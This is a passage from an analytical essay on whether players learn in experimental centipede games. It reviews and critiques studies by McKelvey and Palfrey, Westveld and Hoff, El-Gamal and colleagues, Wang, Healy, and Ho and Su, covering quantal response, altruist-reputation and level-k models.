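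Students may have made fewer errors in their last game than in their first, since ten rounds of practice with the same screen and the same amounts of money would probably make most people a little more accurate. But the precision estimated in the fitted model is also affected by generosity, beliefs about strangers and the size of the prizes. Its growth could therefore reflect a change in generosity or in beliefs about strangers.

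### From ten games to a hundred

Westveld and Hoff also extended their fitted curves to game 100, by which point nearly every first mover in the model takes at node 1. If this projection is right, the students were moving toward the equilibrium but played too few games to reach it. The projection depends almost entirely on the formula for growth.

Under that formula, the precision in game 100 is about 30 times the base level, although the data cover an increase of only 36%. The predicted take rate at node 1 rises slowly at first, from 9% in game 10 to 17% in game 20 and 24% in game 30. It passes 50% in game 42, when second movers first take at node 2 more than six times in seven, and reaches 98% by game 60. No such steep rise occurred in the laboratory.

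Other growth formulas would fit the first ten games about equally well. If precision rose by a fixed amount per game instead of a fixed percentage, with the same starting and ending levels, the two paths would never be much more than 1% apart during those games, but the predicted take rate at node 1 in game 100 would be about 74%. If practice instead had diminishing returns, as it does for most skills, and precision leveled off at twice its value in game 1, only about 18% of first movers would ever take at node 1, however long they played. The extrapolated curves also use only the average estimates and show no range around them, so they look more certain than they should even if the model is correct.

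It is also hard to see what would cause the later improvement. In the model, precision depends on the number of games played, not on how often a player has faced a particular choice. By game 20, about one game in 200 reaches node 4 in the model. Yet second movers keep getting more accurate at that node, and first movers know they do, even though almost nobody is practising there or watching anyone else do so.

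Compte (2023), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, gives a reason why precision might stop growing. People can only get better at judging what an option is worth if the behaviour around them stays stable for long enough. Compte therefore raises precision in small steps and checks after each one whether play still settles down when everyone keeps responding to what the others did last time. If it doesn't, learning has reached a barrier and precision stops growing.

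In one of his examples, two players each choose one of 100 exit dates in advance, the pot grows steadily, and whoever leaves first gets 70% of it. Play settles if precision is no higher than 0.3, and at 0.3 the most profitable exit date is 42. Between 0.31 and 29.9, play cycles. At a precision of 10, the best exit date falls gradually from 60 to 3 as players undercut each other, then jumps back to 60. This happens because when almost everyone leaves early, there is very little money to win, so players have little reason to care which date they choose and their choices scatter. Once some people are staying late again, waiting becomes profitable. Players would need a precision of about 30 to settle near the equilibrium, but they would have to become that precise while play was cycling.

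How far this applies to the four-node game depends on how students adjust. Compte's players choose a complete plan and compare it with other plans. Westveld and Hoff's players decide at each node, and the cycles can't occur there because the take rate at node 4 depends only on the second movers' precision and so settles immediately. The rate at node 3 depends only on the rate at node 4 and settles a round later, and the other two follow. A student who plans ahead to stop at the second turn is closer to Compte's players, and one who decides at each turn is closer to Westveld and Hoff's, but the records of play don't show which the students were doing.

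The two models also give different predictions about the direction of further change. When Compte applied his method to McKelvey and Palfrey's six-node game and to Nagel and Tang's longer game, it predicted later endings than either experiment produced. He also calculated what each stopping point would have earned against how people actually played, and found that players tended to stop earlier than was most profitable. He argues that if they were choosing by expected payoff, more experience should lead them to wait longer. He adds that they may not have been, since a player who dislikes risk or fears regret might take the money early anyway.

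## Does each student learn, or only the average?

The models so far treat all the students in a role as interchangeable, but the same falling average can come from very different patterns of individual behavior. Every student might take slightly sooner with practice, or a third of them might change a lot while the rest don't change at all. Some might even take later. Westveld and Hoff therefore fitted a second model, in which each of the 58 students has their own precision and learning rate. The evidence of learning is much weaker in this model, especially for second movers, though this is partly due to a technical choice in the analysis.

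### Ten games by one student are not ten students

A student's games tend to resemble one another, so a second game by the same student adds less information than a game by a new student.

*Analyzing Clustered Data* (Moen, Fricano-Kugler and colleagues, 2016) shows how much this can matter, using an experiment that tested whether giving mice fatty acids changes the size of their brain cells. Neuroscientists measured many cells in each of a few mice. An analysis that treated every cell as independent found a difference of 3.15 units with a standard error of 1.90, which is close to statistical significance (p = 0.099). A model that allowed for differences between mice gave 1.56 units with a standard error of 5.04 (p = 0.756).

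Comparing first movers with second movers raises the same problem, because each student plays only one role. In the common-parameter model, first movers had higher base precision than second movers in every draw from the fitted distribution. But that model treated the 281 games as independent, even though only 29 students played each role.

Steady habits largely cancel out of the learning rate, as they do from the slope of the endings. But if students change at different speeds, a model that ignores those differences can find an average trend where there is none. Schielzeth and Forstmeier (2008), in *Conclusions beyond support*, simulated 30 individuals whose trends varied around an average of zero. A model that let individuals differ in their level but not in their trend found a significant average trend in 23% of one set of simulations and 9.5% of another, where 5% would be correct. Letting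 the trends differ brought the rate back to about 5%.

They also point out that measuring the same individuals more often does little to fix this. Ten more games would show more precisely how fast these 29 first movers learn, but it would take more first movers to show how fast first movers learn in general. The average can also be a poor guide to individuals. In Schielzeth and Forstmeier's data on zebra finches, later eggs in the laying sequence were larger on average, but females varied so much that about one in five would show the opposite trend.

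Ignoring differences between players can also lead a researcher to the wrong theory of learning. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, shows that pooling players who differ can strongly bias the results toward reinforcement learning, in which people repeat choices that have worked well, over belief learning, in which they update their forecasts of what others will do. If a student passes out of habit, their past choices predict their later ones, and a researcher using a pooled model can mistake that habit for a response to past winnings.

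### What the common-parameter model misses

The common-parameter model reproduced the slope of the endings well in Westveld and Hoff's posterior predictive check. The Bayesian p-value, the share of simulated experiments with a slope at least as extreme as the observed one, was 0.421. A value near zero would mean that the model almost never produces a slope that extreme.

The test for differences between students uses an F-statistic, which divides the variation between students' average endings by the variation among each student's own games. Endings in the first round had a standard deviation of just under one node, so even identical students' ten-game averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 of a node by chance. The real students differed by much more. None of the 20,000 simulations produced an F-statistic as large as the real one for either role, so p was 0 for both first and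 second movers.

### A separate learning rate for each student

In the random-effects model, a student's precision in game *t* is e^(δ + β*t*), where δ sets the student's base level and β is their learning rate. A student with a β of 0.1 becomes about 10% more precise with each game, and a student with a negative β becomes less precise. The model assumes that the first movers' values of δ come from one bell curve and their values of β from another, and that second movers have two curves of their own. Each student's estimates therefore depend partly on the games of other students in the same role. If a student's own games provide little information about their learning rate, the estimate is close to the average for the role.

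Giving every student separate parameters makes it harder to accept QRE's assumption that players know each other's error rates. If everyone in a role has the same precision, players only need to know how precise people in the other role generally are. If all 58 students differ, a first mover would need to know how accurate her current opponent is and how fast he is improving, even though she has never played him and the computer hides his identity. That knowledge would affect her choices. Westveld and Hoff borrow an example from McKelvey and Palfrey, in which a chess expert might change her strategy if she knew her opponent was a beginner.

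They therefore assumed that each student responds to the average player in the other role. At node 3, the first mover predicts what an average second mover would do at node 4, then chooses with her own precision. At node 2, the second mover predicts what an average first mover would do at node 3, but uses his own error rate to predict his own choice at node 4.

This is a weaker assumption about the students, but still a strong one. They are assumed to know the true averages from the first game, including how fast the other side will later improve. In Westveld and Hoff's model, the average also covers all 29 students in the other role, although nobody met more than ten of them. If the second movers in one room took unusually early, the model cannot capture any response by the first movers in that room.

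### Who learned?

For both roles, the 95% credible interval for the average learning rate includes zero. Given the model and its prior assumptions, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. The median estimate of a student's own learning rate is positive for 22 of the 29 first movers and 13 of the 29 second movers. A positive median means only that the student is more likely than not to have become more precise.

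One sentence in the preprint makes these results easy to misread. Westveld and Hoff write that 95% of the first-mover population and 51% of the second-mover population "will have a mean for β that is greater than zero". A population has only one mean, so these figures are almost certainly the posterior probabilities that each group's average learning rate is positive. This reading also fits the 95% intervals, which include zero, because an interval would exclude zero only if the probability were above 97.5%. If 95% of first movers had improved, about 27 or 28 of them should have positive medians, but only 22 do.

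There is fairly good evidence that precision rises among first movers, and almost no evidence either way for second movers. The count of 22 positive estimates out of 29 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model pulls each estimate towards the role's average. The estimates therefore aren't independent, and the count can't be judged by the odds of getting 22 or more heads in 29 independent coin flips, which are about 1 in 250.

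The difference between the roles matters for explaining why games came to end earlier. Under the common-parameter model, which forced both roles to learn at the same rate, this trend began with second movers becoming more accurate at node 4. The random-effects results do not support that first step.

Second movers could still have started taking earlier without becoming more accurate. Under the common-parameter estimates, first movers' take rate at node 3 rises from 50% to 83% over ten games. A second mover whose precision never changed would respond by raising his take rate at node 2 from 27% to 49%, because passing would more often leave him with forty cents. Average play can therefore change a lot even if players in only one role become more accurate.

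It is less clear that the first movers were improving. Second movers took in only 43 of the 57 games that reached node 4. Against these opponents, passing at node 3 was worth about $2.18 on average, compared with $1.60 for taking. First movers who took more often at node 3 may have been growing more cautious.

### How the prior widens the interval

Westveld and Hoff's random-effects model also uses an inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior for the variance of learning rates between students, and this prior makes it very hard for the interval to exclude zero. They describe the prior as diffuse, meaning that it should have little influence on the result.

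Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows that this prior can strongly influence the estimates. When he used it to reanalyse a study of test coaching in eight schools, it lowered the estimated variation between schools. The coaching effects were large enough to measure in whole test points. Learning rates in the centipede game are only a few hundredths, so the same prior raises their estimated variation.

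Gelman's conversion for these priors indicates how strong the push is. An inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior carries as much information as two extra observations, each one unit from the average. Here, that is like adding two imaginary students whose precision grows or shrinks by a factor of 2.7 per game relative to everyone else's. By comparison, the common-parameter estimate was 3.5% growth per game.

Suppose that all 29 first movers learned at the same rate, and that the researchers could measure each student's rate perfectly. With this prior, the model would still estimate a standard deviation of about 0.25 between students. The 95% interval for the average would extend about 0.1 to either side, so if the shared rate were 0.034, it would run from about −0.06 to 0.13. Real data are much noisier, so the actual intervals must be wider. This analysis therefore had almost no chance of excluding zero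 if students learned at the rate the common-parameter model found.

The prior also affects the counts of individual students. Under this prior, learning rates vary widely, so the model does little to pull noisy estimates towards the average. Some medians would fall below zero by chance even if every student were improving slowly. The seven first movers and sixteen second movers without positive medians may therefore still have learned.

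Gelman recommends putting the prior on the standard deviation instead, using either a uniform distribution or a half-t, which is the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with long tails. In most of the settings simulated in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation than inverse-gamma priors did, but longer intervals. Refitting the centipede model with a prior suited to learning rates of a few per cent per game would show how much of the uncertainty came from the students rather than from the prior.

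A better prior wouldn't make up for the shortage of data. Each student played nine or ten games and made at most two choices in each. Over the whole session, 57 games reached node 4, or about two per second mover. Two decisions can't show whether someone is becoming more accurate at that node, so the model's estimate of a second mover's learning has to rest almost entirely on node 2, where the better choice depends on what he expects a stranger to do.

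### The second movers who don't fit

Westveld and Hoff repeated their checks on the random-effects model. The table gives the p-values for both models.

| Feature of the data | Common-parameter model | Random-effects model |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the endings | 0.421 | 0.272 |
| Differences among first movers | 0 | 0.057 |
| Differences among second movers | 0 | 0 |
| Differences between sessions | 0.056 | 0.118 |

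The new model only just passes the check on first movers, and these checks are lenient because they use the same games that the researchers used to fit the model. It fails completely on second movers. Giving each of them a separate precision and learning rate hardly improved the match. (The session check compares average endings, so it can't show whether one session supplied most of the decline.)

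The published version of the analysis gives a more favourable impression. It appeared in a journal in 2013, after the preprint, which dates from March 2010 even though the circulating copy is dated 2018. In the published abstract, Westveld and Hoff leave out the comparison with earlier models and present the random-effects model as the main result. They write that it appropriately reflects both how players adapt and how they differ in adapting. That is hard to reconcile with the preprint's result for second movers, and they mention no altruist group or other addition that would repair the fit. They also attribute to classic game theory the idea that players learn the equilibrium through repeated play, but the backward solution requires players to take at node 1 in their first game.

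The model probably fails on second movers because it allows students to differ only in their precision and how fast it changes. A second mover with zero precision passes at node 4 half the time, and one with higher precision passes there less often. He therefore passes at both of his nodes in at most about a quarter of the games where he gets the chance. The model can't account for a student who passes at both nodes in game after game.

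Westveld and Hoff suggest adding a subgroup of altruists among the second movers. But they warn that only a few of the 29 might belong to it, so the estimates could depend heavily on the priors.

The model also can't produce the opposite kind of player, a cautious student who takes the eighty cents at node 2 every time. Passing there has the higher expected payoff as long as first movers take at node 3 less than about six times in seven, so a more precise second mover passes more often. Adding a subgroup of altruists wouldn't explain these cautious students.

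Iriberri and colleagues give another reason to doubt that altruists are what the explanation lacks. They studied people's initial responses to many different centipede games, before any learning, and found too much variety for a single model to explain. Level-k reasoning accounted for some people's departures from equilibrium and QRE for other people's, while models based on preferences, such as concern for the other player's payoff, added very little. If McKelvey and Palfrey's second movers were similarly mixed, they differed in how they reasoned about the game as well as in how accurately they chose, and no set of individual error rates would capture the differences in reasoning.

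## Do players learn to reason backward, or learn how others play?

A student who takes earlier after a few games may have learned only that strangers pass less often than she expected, without reasoning any better than before. McKelvey and Palfrey first explained their data by proposing that selfish players understand backward induction but pass because they can't tell whether an opponent is selfish too.

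### Why a selfish player would pass

The explanation assumes that a small group of players are altruists, who pass at every node, and that everyone else wants only money but knows that altruists exist. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson had worked out the logic in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1982). In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, backward induction implies that both players should defect from the start, but they may cooperate for a long time if each sees a small chance that the other isn't purely selfish. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated that about 5% of their students were altruists.

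To see how so few could matter, suppose that one player in twenty is an altruist and that nobody makes errors. Only an altruist would then pass at node 4 of the four-node game, so a first mover at node 3 expects to earn more by passing only if the chance that her opponent is an altruist is above one in seven.

If selfish second movers always took at node 2, the first mover would know that anyone who passed there was an altruist, and she would pass again at node 3. A selfish second mover could then pass at node 2 and collect $3.20 at node 4 instead of $0.80 at node 2. But if all selfish second movers passed, the first mover would learn nothing from a pass. She would still put the chance of an altruist at one in twenty and take at node 3, leaving the second mover with $0.40. In equilibrium, selfish second movers pass just often enough that one in seven of those who pass is an altruist. Since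 altruists are 5% of second movers, 35% of second movers must pass at node 2, and most of them are selfish players imitating altruists.

At node 1, a first mover who passes has a 35% chance of reaching node 3, where she can take $1.60, and a 65% chance of ending up with $0.20. Passing earns her an average of 0.35 × $1.60 + 0.65 × $0.20 = $0.69, compared with $0.40 from taking. Every selfish first mover therefore passes at node 1, and would still pass if only one player in forty were an altruist.

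The same reasoning gives take rates of 0%, 65%, 86% and 86% at the four nodes. In the last round, the students' rates at the first three nodes were 10%, 54% and 83%, a close match for a calculation with one adjustable number.

This could also explain learning, if students start out wrong about how many altruists there are. The predicted take rate at node 2 is about 30% if players believe one person in ten is an altruist, and 53% if they believe it's one in fifteen. The students' actual rate rose from 28% in the first round to 54% in the last. A modest drop in the share of altruists they expected could have produced that rise, without anyone reasoning better. The calculation fits less well at node 3, where it predicts 86% under either belief but first movers began at only 52%. Errors may explain some of the gap, and the model that McKelvey and Palfrey fitted did allow for them.

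Altruism turned out to be a poor explanation for passing, since Engineering & Science reports that over half of the constant-sum games also went beyond the first move. But a selfish player gains as much from an opponent who passes because he misunderstood the game as from one who passes out of generosity, so she would still benefit from learning how common such opponents are.

### Do players carry lessons to the next opponent?

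In an experiment published in 1993, El-Gamal and colleagues tested whether students learn about people in general from the opponents they meet. They divided 76 Caltech undergraduates into 19 groups of four, each with two first movers and two second movers. Every student played a three-node game twice, once against each of the two group members in the other role. Students saw only their own games, and with 12 or 16 people in the room, they didn't know who else was in their group.

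| How the game ends | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
|---|---|---|
| First mover takes at node 1 | $4 | $1 |
| Second mover takes at node 2 | $2 | $8 |
| First mover takes at node 3 | $16 | $4 |
| Nobody takes | $8 | $32 |

El-Gamal and colleagues compared two models. In both, some players are altruists, and a player sometimes gets confused and chooses either move with equal probability. Each player has their own upper limit for the share of altruists and considers every value below it equally likely. Players in both models also learn about an opponent during a game, since a pass is evidence that the opponent is an altruist.

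In the updating model, players use the first game to revise their estimate of how many altruists there are. They also anticipate the value of this information, which gives a first mover an extra reason to pass in her first game. In the non-updating model, players keep their original estimate and strategy against the second opponent. The updating model was much harder to solve because a player's strategy in it consists of ten probabilities instead of two.

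Most experimenters decide in advance how many people to recruit. Here, the researchers started with even odds on the two models, recalculated the odds after each group, and planned to stop when the odds crossed an upper or lower boundary. They set the boundaries by weighing the cost of another group against the loss from choosing the wrong model, which they put at a hundred times that cost. The boundaries also depended on how much they expected a group to reveal, which was very little. The upper boundary was low enough to stop the experiment at the odds they had reached. By their formula, this means they expected a typical group to raise the odds by less than 5% if the updating model was true.

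Students came in whole sessions, so the experiment could stop only at the end of one. The odds in favour of updating at those points were:

| Session | Groups so far | Odds for updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.07 to 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.68 to 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.26 to 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 2.60 to 1 |
| 5 | 19 | 4.67 to 1 |

Between these points the odds moved even more, reaching 9.1 to 1 after the ninth group and falling to 1.2 to 1 after the eleventh. The order of groups within a session was arbitrary, so those particular highs and lows mean little, but they show how much a few students could change the result. The researchers stopped after the nineteenth group and accepted the updating model.

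For someone who began undecided, odds of 4.67 to 1 amount to an 82% probability that students update, which is only a modest reason to lean towards that view. Even if students never updated, an experimenter who kept checking the odds could see them reach 4.67 at some point in up to 21% of experiments. The researchers had also collected the first twelve groups for an earlier version of the study, which used a different model of the players. The seven later groups multiplied the odds by 3.7.

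The result also depends on what students believed when they arrived. El-Gamal and colleagues recalculated the odds under four other assumptions about those starting beliefs:

| Upper limits on the share of altruists spread between | Odds for updating |
|---|---|
| 0 and 5% | 16.68 to 1 |
| 0 and 20% | 5.04 to 1 |
| 0 and 25% (main analysis) | 4.67 to 1 |
| 0 and 30% | 2.18 to 1 |
| 0 and 50% | 0.005 to 1 |

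The last line gives odds of about 200 to 1 against updating. This isn't a strong objection by itself, because the assumption behind it fits the data badly. Even the better of the two models under that assumption makes the students' choices about 1,600 times less probable than the updating model does in the main analysis. But the odds in favor of updating fall steadily as the assumed beliefs become more optimistic, so we can't conclude from the experiment that students updated without knowing their initial beliefs, which nobody asked them about. El-Gamal and colleagues also didn't test a different shape for each student's beliefs, since that would have taken hundreds more hours on the supercomputer.

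### Learning that leads away from the equilibrium

The updating model estimated that about one student in five was an altruist, and that students so confused that they chose at random made about another 15% of moves. The fitted upper limits imply that students had expected only about one in twenty to be altruists. Students who learned from experience would therefore tend to find others more willing to pass than they had expected, and become more willing to pass themselves. The updating model did better than the other model, and it predicts that learning on the whole leads students away from the backward solution.

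The researchers printed the result of every game, so it is possible to check the direction without either model.

| Where the game ended | First games | Second games |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Node 2 | 12 | 9 |
| Node 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Nobody took | 6 | 5 |

First movers took immediately in 12 of 38 games both times, and the average ending point hardly changed. Two games are too few to rule out a slow drift like the one in the four-node sessions. Still, these students, playing for stakes ten times as high, took at node 1 far more often than the earlier students ever did, and playing one game didn't make them do so more often.

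The first opponent's choice did affect how first movers played their next game. Of the 38 first movers, 26 passed at node 1 in their first game and so saw their opponent's response. Fourteen of these opponents passed, and none of those 14 first movers took at node 1 in the next game. The other 12 opponents took, and 4 of those 12 first movers then took at node 1 against a new opponent. If the first opponent's choice had no effect, a gap that wide would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

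This comparison rests on four students and nobody planned it in advance. But it needs no assumption about altruists, error rates or starting beliefs. All 26 had made the same first move, and a random draw had decided whom they faced. A student who was working out the logic of the game should have got there about as easily after either result. (The second movers show no such pattern. Of those who passed at node 2 in their first game and reached it again, five out of five passed again if the first mover had been generous to them, and five out of six did if she had taken.)

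Both models assume that players already know backward induction, so neither could be used to detect a student who learned it. The odds compare two accounts of what such players do with their experience. They don't measure whether real students reasoned backward in their first game or had learned to by their second.

### Asking players what they expect

An experimenter who knows a player's forecast can check whether the player's choice was a sensible response to it. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, collected forecasts from 120 University of Pittsburgh undergraduates over 15 rounds of a three-node game, with new random pairings each round. Half played a version in which the total payoff grew, and half played one in which it stayed at 50 points. Wang chose the payoffs so that the same forecasts would justify passing in both versions. The first mover should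 pass at node 1 if she thinks the second mover is more than one-third likely to pass in reply, and the second mover should pass if he thinks she is more than two-thirds likely to pass again at node 3.

Each player wrote down a full plan before play and then made forecasts, with extra points for accuracy. The first mover said whether the second mover was more likely to take or pass. The second mover had the harder task of estimating the percentage chance of each combination of the first mover's plan and her forecast about him. He gave these estimates at the start, and again if he learned that she had passed.

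Choices often matched forecasts, at a rate not significantly below 80% for either role. The rate was higher in the constant-sum game than in the growing one. This difference was clear for first movers but less clear for second movers.

The measure for first movers has a flaw, however. A first mover who sees a 40% chance that her opponent will pass should pass, because 40% is above her threshold of one third. But if asked which move is more likely, she should answer that he will take. Wang counts that combination as a failure to choose the best reply. If she takes instead, which is wrong given her forecast, Wang counts it as a best reply. The simple question puts every forecast between 33% and 50% on the wrong side of the threshold. Wang argues that the question loses nothing because the threshold is below one half, but that is why these errors occur. The true rate of best replies among first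 movers could therefore be higher or lower than the reported one. If forecasts in that range were more common when the total grew, and most of the first movers who held them passed, the flaw could account for some of the difference between the two games.

Beliefs changed with experience only in the constant-sum game. Over 15 rounds, second movers became steadily more confident that first movers were choosing sensibly, and that first movers expected the same of them. The growing-sum game also lasted 15 rounds, 50% more than McKelvey and Palfrey's sessions, so if practice at such a game teaches students to credit each other with backward reasoning, the learning was too slow to show up here.

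Wang's explanation is that some players like a larger total for its own sake, which gives them a reason to pass and leaves everyone else unsure what to expect. The journal version, *Belief and higher‐order belief in the centipede games* (Wang, 2023), concludes only that such players "may play a part". If this explanation is right, the second movers in the growing-sum game had no mistake to correct, because it is reasonable to be unsure what strangers want, and practice won't remove that doubt.

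### Selfish players with generous opponents

Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, tried to measure those wants. Students at Ohio State University played a six-node game four times against different opponents. In the last two games they also reported how much they valued each possible ending, what they expected their opponent to do, and how likely it was that the opponent was choosing rationally. The payments gave them a reason to answer honestly. Each student played one of three versions, which differed in how much a player risks by passing.

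| | Low risk | High risk | Winner takes nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass risks | $1 | $2 | $14 to $22 |
| to gain | $5 | $1 | $4 |
| Selfish player should pass if chance of a pass in reply is above | 17% | 67% | 78% to 85% |
| Decisions at which the player's stated values favour passing whatever the opponent does next | 43.7% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Next move is a best reply to own forecast | 83.8% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
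| Whole plan is a best reply to own forecast | 58.0% | 49.4% | 48.1% |

In the low-risk game, players at nearly half of the decision points preferred to give up a dollar so that a stranger could have about six dollars more. They passed in 90% of those cases. Those passes alone imply an overall passing rate of at least 39%, far above the 17% a selfish player needs to make passing worthwhile. Over half of the other players expected passing to be at least that common, so passing was a good bet for them.

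That differs from the logic of Kreps and his co-authors, because selfish players don't need to pretend to be altruists when altruists are at 40%. At 5% they do, and the explanation works only if opponents draw the right conclusion from each pass. Healy prefers the 40% account for centipede games with fast-growing payoffs, and cites experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contradict the other. The forecasts fit the account Healy prefers. They moved by nearly ten percentage points on average from one node to the next, but up and down about equally. If players had taken each pass as a sign of altruism, their forecasts should have shifted mostly in one direction.

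It's less certain that selfish players were thinking of altruists when they forecast a pass. Most people guessed that their opponent's values resembled their own, and selfish players guessed 78% of the time that their opponent was selfish. If they expected selfish opponents to pass by mistake, those who thought a pass more likely should have rated their opponents less rational. They tended to rate them more rational, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

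The share of altruists also varied fivefold with the payoffs. A student who would give up $1 to hand someone $6 may well refuse to give up $14. This makes the share of altruists an odd thing for players to learn, because a student who learned it in McKelvey and Palfrey's four-node game would have to learn it again if the amounts changed.

The best-reply rates in the table need careful reading because they leave out decisions to take at node 1. Healy couldn't measure whether those were best replies, since a player who has ended the game has no further forecast to give. In the winner-takes-nearly-all game, this excludes most players and leaves 60 decisions, many by people who had passed when hardly anyone else did. The low-risk figures rest on 266 decisions and deserve more weight.

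In that game, students chose a sensible next move 84% of the time but had a sensible complete plan only 58% of the time. Part of the gap exists because there are more possible plans than moves, which leaves more ways to be wrong. Part of it probably reflects the difficulty of thinking several moves ahead, even when students use their own forecasts. If so, this is one of the few places in these data where we can distinguish a lack of backward reasoning from a player's beliefs about other players.

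Healy (2017) warned in *Epistemic Experiments*, an early talk on the project, that asking for all this information could change how people play. Players made similar choices in follow-up sessions without the questions in seven of the project's eight games, all but a coordination game. A harder problem is that the stated values cover only the money each player receives. In a prisoner's dilemma from the same project, 18 of the 45 students who cooperated had reported values under which defecting was better whatever the other player did. They may have valued the act of cooperating. A centipede player who passes because taking feels rude would look equally irrational on this measure, and practice at backward induction would not change that choice.

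### What separates the two kinds of learning

Experience with other people shifts a player's forecasts toward how those people behave. Backward induction lets a player forecast the moves of someone they have never watched, starting from what that person would want at the last node. Learning it should therefore make a student's forecasts depend less on the opponents they have met, and should improve their complete plans as well as their next moves.

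An experimenter could measure both changes by asking students for percentage forecasts and full plans before every game, starting with the first. If forecasts shifted from round to round while plans fitted them no better than before, the students would be learning about people. They would be learning to reason if their plans fitted their forecasts better and better. Wang followed players for long enough but asked first movers too coarse a question. Healy asked precise enough questions, but only in the last two of four games, so the answers can't show how forecasts changed with experience.

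Frequent taking at node 1 wouldn't show that players reason backward either. In Healy's winner-takes-nearly-all game, 68% of first movers took immediately in their first game, 52% in the second, 55% in the third and 68% in the fourth. These students matched the backward solution about as often with no experience as after three games. But taking $15 at once is the right choice for anyone less than 78% sure that a stranger will pass. A first mover needs to think only one move ahead to see that, and may never have considered what would happen at node 6.

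## Do players learn to reason more steps ahead?

A student may be able to think one or two moves ahead but not four, and practice may help the student think further ahead. The level-k model classifies players by how many steps they reason. A level-0 player ignores the opponent, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to a player one level below.

### Counting steps in the four-node game

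Suppose a level-0 player flips a coin at every node. At node 3, a level-1 first mover can take $1.60 or pass for an even chance of $0.80 or $6.40, which is worth $3.60 on average. She passes there and at node 1. A level-1 second mover takes at node 4, because $3.20 is more than $1.60. At node 2 he passes, because an even chance of $0.40 or $3.20 is worth more than the $0.80 he would get by taking.

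A level-2 first mover expects her opponent to take at node 4, so she takes at node 3. A level-3 second mover expects the first mover to take at node 3, so he takes at node 2. A level-4 first mover expects her opponent to take at node 2, so she takes at node 1.

| Level | First mover | Second mover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes at both nodes | Takes at node 4 |
| 2 | Takes at node 3 | Takes at node 4 |
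| 3 | Takes at node 3 | Takes at node 2 |
| 4 | Takes at node 1 | Takes at node 2 |

Each extra step of reasoning changes the play of only one role. A second mover who goes from one step to two plays exactly as before, so if every player began to reason one step further, the choices of about half of them would not change.

Ho and Su assume that a level-0 player always passes, which leads to the same table. In their version, a player's level determines how far from the end of the game she takes, however long the game is. First-round play partly fits this. In both the four-node and the six-node game, 66% of McKelvey and Palfrey's first-round games ended at the second- or third-to-last node. But 34% of the four-node games went past those nodes, compared with 14% of the six-node games, and there were only 29 games of each length.

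### Deeper reasoning, or deeper opponents?

In Ho and Su's *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (2013), players can change level between games. Each player starts with a guess about her opponents' level and plays one level above it. This guess has the same weight as evidence from a certain number of games. After each game, she adds her latest opponent's level to the evidence, then chooses the level that earns the most against that mix of opponents.

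Suppose a first mover starts out expecting opponents to pass at every node, and gives that guess the same weight as one observed game. Nobody in the model plays that way, so every opponent she meets is evidence against her guess. After six games, the guess makes up one seventh of the total weight in her beliefs. At that point passing at node 3 is no longer worthwhile, so she moves up to level 2.

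Once all the level-1 players have moved up, the level-2 players notice that nobody plays at level 1, and they move up in turn. Ho and Su compare this to falling dominoes, but each step takes longer than the one before because each player's tally now includes a long record of lower-level opponents. The first step takes six games, the second takes 42 more and the third another 294, so it would take 342 games for every first mover to start taking at node 1. This predicted speed depends heavily on how much players are assumed to remember. If they remembered only their last opponent, each step would take a single game.

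Players in this model don't learn to reason more deeply. Ho and Su describe them as "not constrained by reasoning ability" because they can work out every level, including the backward solution, before the first game. A student plays at level 1 because she expects to earn more that way, and she may know that some of her opponents are playing at a higher level. If she keeps meeting lower-level opponents, she can move back down. The model therefore explains unravelling entirely through what players expect of each other.

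An experimenter could tell a student that her opponents are experts, to test whether her beliefs about them or her own reasoning is holding her back. If her beliefs were the only obstacle, she should jump several levels at once, but if she couldn't follow the longer chain of reasoning, the news wouldn't help her much.

The model also assumes that players don't learn during a game. A second mover who expected the first mover to take at node 1, and sees her pass, doesn't revise his guess until the game is over. Ho and Su give two reasons for this. The tally at the end of the game is the same whether or not players learn during it, and learning during the game would make second movers pass more than the students did. The second reason points to a slight problem for the model, because it is hard to see why students who revise their beliefs between games would ignore a surprising pass in the middle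 of one.

*A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games* lets the level-0 player adapt to past play too. In such a model, students could start taking earlier even if they all stayed at the same level, because level-0 behavior had changed.

### How well does the dynamic model fit?

Ho and Su fitted the model separately to McKelvey and Palfrey's Caltech and Pasadena students, using the same settings for the four-node and six-node games. The table gives the log-likelihoods. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

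| Model | Caltech | Pasadena |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k, levels can change | −305.8 | −514.7 |
| Level-k, levels fixed | −312.3 | −514.7 |
| Selfish players who may imitate altruists | −329.8 | −518.8 |
| Backward induction plus random errors | −357.1 | −646.5 |
| Players who dislike unequal payoffs | −357.1 | −646.5 |

The two groups apparently started at nearly the same levels. In the model, 27% of the Caltech students start at level 1, 35% at level 2, 23% at level 3 and the rest higher. But the groups responded differently to experience. The Caltech students' first guesses had only about as much weight as a quarter of a game's experience, so the level-1 players moved up after the second round. The best fit for the Pasadena students has no learning.

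Some of these rival models are weak. Backward induction with errors fits best when it treats practically every ending as random. The model of players who dislike unequal payoffs fails because its players all have the same preferences and know that they do, so games end either immediately or never. Players with different preferences could easily stop somewhere in between. The altruist model comes within about four points of level-k for Pasadena. Ho and Su don't test QRE.

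The working paper also makes the Pasadena fit look worse than it is. It prints predictions of 26%, 39%, 27% and 8% for games ending at nodes 1 to 4, but these don't follow from its own estimates. Recalculating from the estimates gives 14%, 32%, 37% and 17%, much closer to the actual 8%, 31%, 42% and 16%. So fixed levels of reasoning describe quite well where the Pasadena students' four-node games ended.

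Ho and Su's figures for the first two rounds and the later rounds also allow a direct comparison of the two colleges. In this comparison, a game in which nobody takes counts as ending one step after the last node.

| | Average ending, rounds 1–2 | Average ending, rounds 3–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech, four-node | 3.20 | 2.66 |
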